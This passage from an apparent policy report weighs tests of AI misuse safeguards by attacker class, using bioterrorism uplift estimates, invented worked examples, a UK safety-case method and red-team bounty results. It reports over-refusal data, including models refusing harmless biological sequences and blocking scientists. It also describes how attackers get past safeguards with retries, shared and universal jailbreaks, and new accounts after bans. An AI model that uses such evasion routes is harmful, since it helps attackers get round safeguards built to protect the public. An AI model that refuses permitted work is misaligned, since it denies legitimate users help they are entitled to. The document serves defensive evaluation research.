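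In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how many lone attackers might engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He compares the present with a future in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps plan the attack. The table gives his main estimates, with their product in the last row.

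| Estimate | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Able people who would try in a year, per million | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Capable attackers expected in 1,000 years | 9, rising to 18 | 6, rising to 132 | 2, rising to 40 |

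Under the present estimates, the biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people but 53% of the capable attackers. In the future scenario, their share falls to about 9%, even though their number doubles, because so many graduates become capable. Developers therefore have reason to worry about experts first, and about novices once laboratory trials start to show large gains. The Active Site result was well short of the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario.

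After allowing for attackers who get caught and viruses that fail to spread, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave a similar starting figure for deaths, and their median for the future scenario was 8,000 a year. All these numbers are based on judgement, and Righetti's range for the future annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to nearly 13%.

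The model covers only individuals and very small groups. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes two biosecurity specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Adding states and terrorist groups to the model would probably increase the share of risk that comes from trained people, since an organisation can hire experts and buy equipment.

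### Whether materials and skill are the real limit

Some specialists object that information was never the main obstacle. CSIS argues that progress in the life sciences generally depends on access to materials and laboratories, which AI cannot supply. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that amateur biology could provide bioterrorists with the knowledge, tools and equipment they need as a myth. If these critics are right, most attackers would be no closer to a weapon even with an AI model that answered every question.

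Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) take the opposite view in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, arguing that security concerns in biology are increasingly about information rather than materials, and that existing security measures handle dangerous information poorly.

The evidence supports the objection when the attacker is a novice. In the Active Site trial, participants had a laboratory, supplies and weeks of paid time, and around 94% still didn't finish the core tasks. A real novice would also have to find the money and materials without attracting attention. Checks on synthetic DNA orders could stop them even if every safeguard on the AI model failed.

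The objection is much weaker for someone who already works in a laboratory. A virologist with equipment, samples and practical skill may be missing only one idea or the solution to a failed experiment, which AI may be able to provide. The Yemeni group likewise had rockets but needed software. Physical barriers provide less protection against these attackers, so the model's safeguards matter more.

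The most useful missing evidence is a laboratory trial in which trained biologists attempt difficult but harmless tasks, half of them using current AI models. It should measure how long they take and which mistakes they recover from, as well as whether they finish, because many experts would eventually finish without AI. If AI cut an expert's work from a year to four months, a long enough trial would show the same success rate with or without it, but the police would have eight fewer months to notice the work.

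## Combining the test results for each harm

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone finishes a trial that would establish how much it helps experts. They usually have a naive result, an adaptive result and some idea of who causes each harm, which a short formula can combine.

### The weighting formula

First divide the people who might cause a harm into classes, such as casual users and determined attackers. The expected added harm from each class in a year is:

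N × s × u × H

- N is the number of attempts, counting one person's whole effort as one attempt, retries included.
- s is the chance of getting past the safeguards, taken from the test that imitates that class.
- u is the uplift, expressed here as the added chance that an attempt that gets past the safeguards ends in harm, compared with the same person using the next best tool.
- H is the harm per success.

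In the earlier example, a model raised novices' success from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100. The uplift ratio was 3, but u is the difference between the two rates, 0.2. The formula uses the difference because the ratio can be infinite.

Safeguard tests measure only s. The other three factors determine how much each test matters, so a test's weight is its class's share of the total N × u × H. The weighted failure rate for a harm is the sum of each test's failure rate times its weight.

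Formulas like this are common in research on terrorism. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that most define terrorism risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In this formula, N is the threat, s and u together are the vulnerability, and H is the consequence.

### Fake images and a pathogen

The hypothetical model from the first example fails on 2% of plain requests and 60% of persistent expert attempts. The other inputs below are also invented, so the totals are not forecasts. The unit of harm is victims for fake images and deaths for the pathogen.

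| Harm and class | N | u | H | N × u × H | Weight | s | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, casual users | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 | 99.4% | 2% | 100 |
| Images, determined users | 200 | 0.05 | 3 | 30 | 0.6% | 60% | 18 |
| Pathogen, novices | 50 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 2% | 100 |
| Pathogen, experts | 2 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 80% | 60% | 12,000 |

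The uplift for casual users is 0.5 because half of those who get a picture would otherwise have given up. For determined users it is only 0.05, since nearly all of them would have found a nudify app or an open-weight model.

The weighted failure rate is about 2.3% for images and 48% for the pathogen. A plain average of the two tests would be 31% for both.

Given the weights, cutting the naive failure rate by one percentage point spares 50 people from fake images, while cutting the adaptive rate by one point spares 0.3. For the pathogen, a one-point cut prevents 50 deaths on the naive test and 200 on the adaptive test.

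A class with a small weight can still cause a sizeable share of the harm. Determined users have 0.6% of the weight for images but cause 15% of the expected harm, because they succeed much more often.

### Changing the least certain inputs

Nobody knows most of these inputs well, so a developer should change the doubtful ones and see whether the answer holds.

| Change to the example | Weighted failure rate | Expected added harm |
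|---|---|---|
| Images, no change | 2.3% | 118 victims |
| A tenth of casual users obtain a shared jailbreak that works 60% of the time | 8.1% | 408 victims |
| Every casual user tries up to five times | 9.9% | 498 victims |
| Each successful determined user harms 30 people instead of 3 | 5.3% | 280 victims |
| Pathogen, no change | 48% | 12,100 deaths |
| A tenth of novices obtain the shared jailbreak | 50% | 12,390 deaths |
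| Experts' uplift is a tenth as large | 19% | 1,300 deaths |
| Novices' uplift is ten times as large | 19% | 13,000 deaths |

The last two rows have the same weighted failure rate, but one has ten times as many deaths. The rate alone therefore can't show whether a model is safe, so a developer should also report the expected harm.

The pathogen result depends very little on the novices. Experts still cause 92% of the expected deaths in both of those rows. For novices to cause as many deaths as experts, their combined attempts and uplift would have to be 120 times as large as in the original example. That would require laboratory gains far larger than any that trials have found.

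The 99.4% weight makes the image result look more secure than it is. Determined users would match the harm from casual users if their N × u × H were only 5.6 times as large, and a single extortionist may well have more than three victims. A naive test that sends each request once could also understate the harm by a factor of four, because it leaves out retries and shared jailbreaks.

### How the UK safety case turns effort into risk

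A single percentage for s works poorly when an attacker can get through by spending enough time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use time instead. The UK AI Security Institute produced this work with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one follows a hypothetical developer through six steps:

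1. Specialists in the harm write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, tries to get the answers. The developer plots each tester's hours against the number of requests answered. Answers score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer doesn't ban the first team, but tells its members when it would have and adds the time to their totals.
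4. The developer combines the results into one estimate of the time needed to get any given number of answers.
5. Specialists estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, the damage per success, and the chance of success after a given time, both without the AI system and with an unprotected version.
6. The developer adds the time spent on evasion to the time the attack would take with the unprotected version. It then calculates how many attackers would persist that long and compares the risk with a world in which it had not released the system.

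Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days, and getting all of them past the safeguards takes another E(r) days. The attacker is then as likely to succeed after r/Q + E(r) days with the protected system as after r/Q days with the unprotected one. The risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist.

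In the following invented example, there are 20 attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 200 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unprotected system | 60 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Protected system | 150 | 2 | 0.2 |

The unprotected system adds 0.7 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.1, so the safeguards remove six-sevenths of the added risk, even though everyone who keeps trying for 150 days gets past them. An attack success rate with no time limit would be 100% and would not show this reduction.

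Testing continues after release, because someone may publish a jailbreak that the red team never found. Testers can look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. The developer also buys up jailbreaks once a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. Responding within a month was soon enough in that case, but the month is an arbitrary choice, and they acknowledge that it would be too slow for harms that take only a few days. It would therefore be too slow for fake images, which take seconds to make, and for the fastest cyberattacks,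 which take hours.

The case also covers only novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In the pathogen example, novices cause less than 1% of the expected deaths, so a developer could make a sound case about them and still barely address the main danger. The developer would need a second case for experts, with different requests, a different estimate of what they could do unaided, and probably a much higher H.

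Within its scope, the method is cautious, because the testers should be better at evading safeguards than the novices they represent and can tackle the requests in whatever order is easiest. The effect is like using the adaptive result for novices as well as experts, which raises the weighted failure rate in the pathogen example from 48% to 60% and the expected deaths from 12,100 to 15,000.

Other assumptions are harder to defend. The model treats time as the only thing AI changes, but AI might also give a novice an idea that no amount of extra time would have produced. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several possible paths, which include showing that an AI model is too weak to help and making society more resilient.

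### Whether the inputs are too uncertain to use

Critics can fairly object that N, u and H are mostly guesses. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of an attack. The answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities, and N and H are both quantities.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) had this problem with a similar formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this cost among five tiers of attacker and calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. The two least skilled tiers account for 73% of the added cost, but Anterola and colleagues say that this share follows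 from how they chose to divide the total, so it doesn't show that testers should concentrate on unskilled attackers. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to produce a number.

The weights are more robust than the totals because they depend only on how the classes compare with each other. If a developer overestimates every class's attempts tenfold, the expected harm is ten times too high but the weights are unchanged. Errors change the weights only when they affect one class more than another, and varying the inputs, as above, is the way to find them. Anterola and colleagues also varied their inputs, and found that $18.25 billion in added harm would remain even if better defences cancelled all the added harm from the two lowest tiers. They compare this with the $1 billion in damage that California law uses to define a catastrophe, though the comparison is loose because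 the legal figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total.

A team that refuses to estimate N is still guessing at it. If the team tests only with experts, it has in effect assumed that experts cause most of the harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe what can happen when researchers skip this question. A 2013 paper helped start a field that studies tiny, calculated changes to images that make AI systems misidentify them. More than 7,700 works that cite it deal with such images. People who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of an attacker using the image method to cause harm in a working system.

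### Attackers who respond to the weighting

Another objection is that attackers can learn what a developer tests and do something else. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that formulas of this type can lead to poor decisions about where to spend money on defence. Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, might read the risk assessment. If defenders rank five possible attacks and the attacker always picks the third because it is poorly guarded and likely to succeed, relying on the ranking makes it wrong.

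Their main example has two targets. An attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people if the target were unprotected. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Even though an attack on B is more likely to succeed, defending both targets then saves an expected 576,000 lives, while defending only B saves 540,000.

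Brown and Cox recommend considering all the attacker behaviour that the defender can't rule out, then choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. The same method works for safeguards. Suppose a developer can choose between two filters for fake images. Filter X fails on 1% of plain requests and 95% of expert attempts, while filter Y fails on 2% of plain requests and 60% of expert attempts.

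| Situation | Victims with filter X | Victims with filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users only ask plainly | 79 | 118 |
| A tenth of casual users obtain a shared jailbreak | 549 | 408 |

X is the better choice under the original weights. But if the developer can't rule out a shared jailbreak, Y is safer because its worst outcome is 408 victims, compared with 549 for X. A developer should therefore set a minimum standard for every test, including those with little weight, and recalculate the weights when it finds from its records that attackers are changing their behaviour. Because attackers can adapt, no weight should fall to zero, though this doesn't justify testing every harm equally.

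### Rescorla's argument about sophisticated users

If safeguards can't stop skilled attackers at all, adaptive tests may be a waste of money. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, comes close to this view in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), a working draft from July, where he argues that it is not practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Skilled users can also turn to open-weight models, and an open model that seems safe at release may become dangerous later as attack methods improve.

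Rescorla would therefore put most of the effort into limiting what attackers can do with AI's help:

- for weapons, restricting the starting materials and watching for people who try to obtain them
- for cyberattacks, fixing or rewriting software in critical systems and widely used free software
- for fraud, making it easier to verify who is calling
- for disinformation, attaching proof of origin to authentic material

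He makes an exception for sexual images. He expects effective rule enforcement by mainstream platforms to reduce the volume of these images significantly, even though determined users will go elsewhere. This agrees with the weights in the image example, where almost all the benefit comes from stopping casual users.

In the formula, his argument is about u. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the hosted one, getting past the hosted model's safeguards adds little, and the weight on the adaptive test shrinks. The argument is strong when existing open-weight models can already cause the harm, but weaker for the most advanced abilities. Rescorla himself says that attackers limited to open-weight models will get results slightly behind the best, and in 2026 a small lead can matter. On the UK institute's hardest simulated network, for instance, OpenAI's models went from failure to success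 within months. If safeguards keep an ability like that from attackers for even six months, defenders can use that time to fix their systems.

He is right that later defences have the advantage of working whichever model the attacker used. If checks on DNA orders stopped half of the attacks in the pathogen example, they would cut the expected deaths from 12,100 to 6,050. To achieve this with safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the adaptive failure rate from 60% to about 30%, and that still wouldn't stop people who use another model or none. A government with limited money might well choose the DNA checks. The developer of a leading model can rarely impose such checks, but it controls its own safeguards, so it still needs to know how well they work against experts.

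### Where to spend the testing budget

Developers shouldn't set testing budgets by the weights alone, because plain requests are cheap and expert time is expensive. About 750 plain requests are enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within one percentage point. Software can send and grade them in an afternoon, so a developer can run a naive test for every harm on every new version.

Further testing is worth paying for if the result could change a decision. Several leading models already refuse nearly every plain request about weapons, so their developers would learn almost nothing about expert attackers from another thousand such requests. For fake images, a developer would learn more from its own records of retries and shared jailbreaks than from hiring jailbreak specialists.

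Experts' time should go mainly to testing for weapons and serious cyberattacks, and the testers have to be very good. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of several versions of Anthropic's filters against requests about weapons. Testers in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated that version's strength. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on a later version without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

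For fraud, surveillance and influence operations, the money is better spent on the long, realistic projects described earlier than on jailbreak specialists.

### Costs to legitimate users

Any safeguard strict enough to stop experts will also hinder other people. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23%. The later version flagged 0.05% and was much cheaper to run. At ten million requests a day, refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000, some of which would be justified.

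Such averages don't show which users lose out, as Fable 5's refusals of rare-disease questions showed. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into a block.

Some of this downside is avoidable. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

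| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins than Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. A biologist would much prefer Opus 4.8, and the difference in safety is small. *BioFirewall* points out that a refusal doesn't mean the model has recognised a hazard. A high refusal rate on toxins may therefore partly reflect general caution.

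The formula can help a developer decide how much blocking to accept. Suppose a stricter filter cuts the adaptive failure rate from 60% to 30% but blocks 100,000 legitimate requests a year. For fake images, it would spare nine victims, or one for every 11,000 blocked requests. For the pathogen, it would prevent 6,000 deaths, or one for every 17 blocked requests. If the experts' uplift were a thousand times smaller, the filter would prevent one pathogen death for every 17,000 blocked requests, and the decision would be much harder. A developer therefore has good reason to find out how much its model helps experts before blocking many scientists.

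### Choosing between refusal, monitoring and verified access

Refusal is the best first defence when a single answer does the harm and most people who want it will give up, as with fake sexual images. Blocking all nude images of real people does little harm to legitimate users, and monitoring alone would catch the misuse only after the picture was made. Refusal works poorly when each request looks innocent, as with scam messages or the parts of a surveillance system, because a filter strict enough to catch those would also block requests from translators and programmers.

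Monitoring suits harms that take many sessions, because the developer can connect requests that reveal little separately. The developer can therefore catch violence planned over months, scam networks and propaganda campaigns without refusing every user who asks something similar. However, everyone whose conversations the developer examines loses privacy, and some of them are wrongly reported to the police. Monitoring is also too slow for the fastest cyberattacks.

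Verified access is most useful for abilities that experts need for both good and bad purposes, such as advanced virology or finding software flaws. Strict filters can then apply to the public while most scientists and security staff continue their work. This disadvantages legitimate users who are hard to vet, such as students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions abroad.

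Verification also has to work extremely well. Anterola and colleagues calculate that access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could carry only about 1.5% of the exposure of public access if the added harm is to stay below $1 billion a year. An identity check that accepted one attacker in 100 would use up two-thirds of that allowance, leaving the remaining third for stolen accounts, dishonest insiders and jailbreaks. Because the 1.5% depends on uncertain inputs, they treat it as a target for auditors, and they don't claim that any existing scheme meets it.

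A developer will usually combine the three. For pathogens, for example, it could refuse detailed questions from the public, give vetted virologists more access, and monitor the virologists too.

### The main attacker and test for each harm

The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence supports the choice of attacker. High means several independent kinds of record agree. Medium means the evidence points one way but comes mostly from a few companies or cases. Low means there are very few cases or important evidence is missing. For example, the choice in the biological row relies partly on Anthropic's five cases (also described in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*), and no laboratory trial with trained biologists yet supports it.

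| Harm | Main attacker | Test to weight most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images of adults and classmates | Casual user of an ordinary product or nudify app | Naive test with several retries and shared jailbreaks | High |
| Child sexual abuse material | Casual users, and organised offenders with private models | Naive test of hosted products; legally authorised test of modified open-weight models | Medium |
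| Written harassment | Angry individual, sometimes a persistent stalker | Naive test that counts usable messages per hour | Low |
| Violence by individuals | Determined person with little skill at jailbreaking | Long conversations that test monitoring and return after a ban | Low |
| Fraud | Organised group with little AI skill | Ordinary-looking requests with retries, several accounts and a choice of models | Medium |
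| Influence operations | Organised group or state body with access to an audience | Campaigns over many sessions that test how soon staff notice | Medium |
| Surveillance | State agency or contractor with a programmer | Complete project divided into innocent-looking parts | Medium |
| Mass data theft | One to four people who can program and use AI agents | Adaptive test of complete attacks, including stolen accounts | High |
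| Espionage | State team with expert staff | Expert adaptive test against active defenders | Medium |
| Sabotage of infrastructure | State team or highly capable criminal group | Expert adaptive test on realistic equipment | Low |
| Biological weapons | Trained scientist with access to a laboratory | Expert adaptive test, combined with an uplift trial of trained biologists | Medium |
| Chemical weapons | Small group with some scientific training | Adaptive test by people with chemistry training | Low |
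| Missiles and drones | Engineers who already have the hardware | Adaptive test over many sessions with the purpose concealed | Medium |
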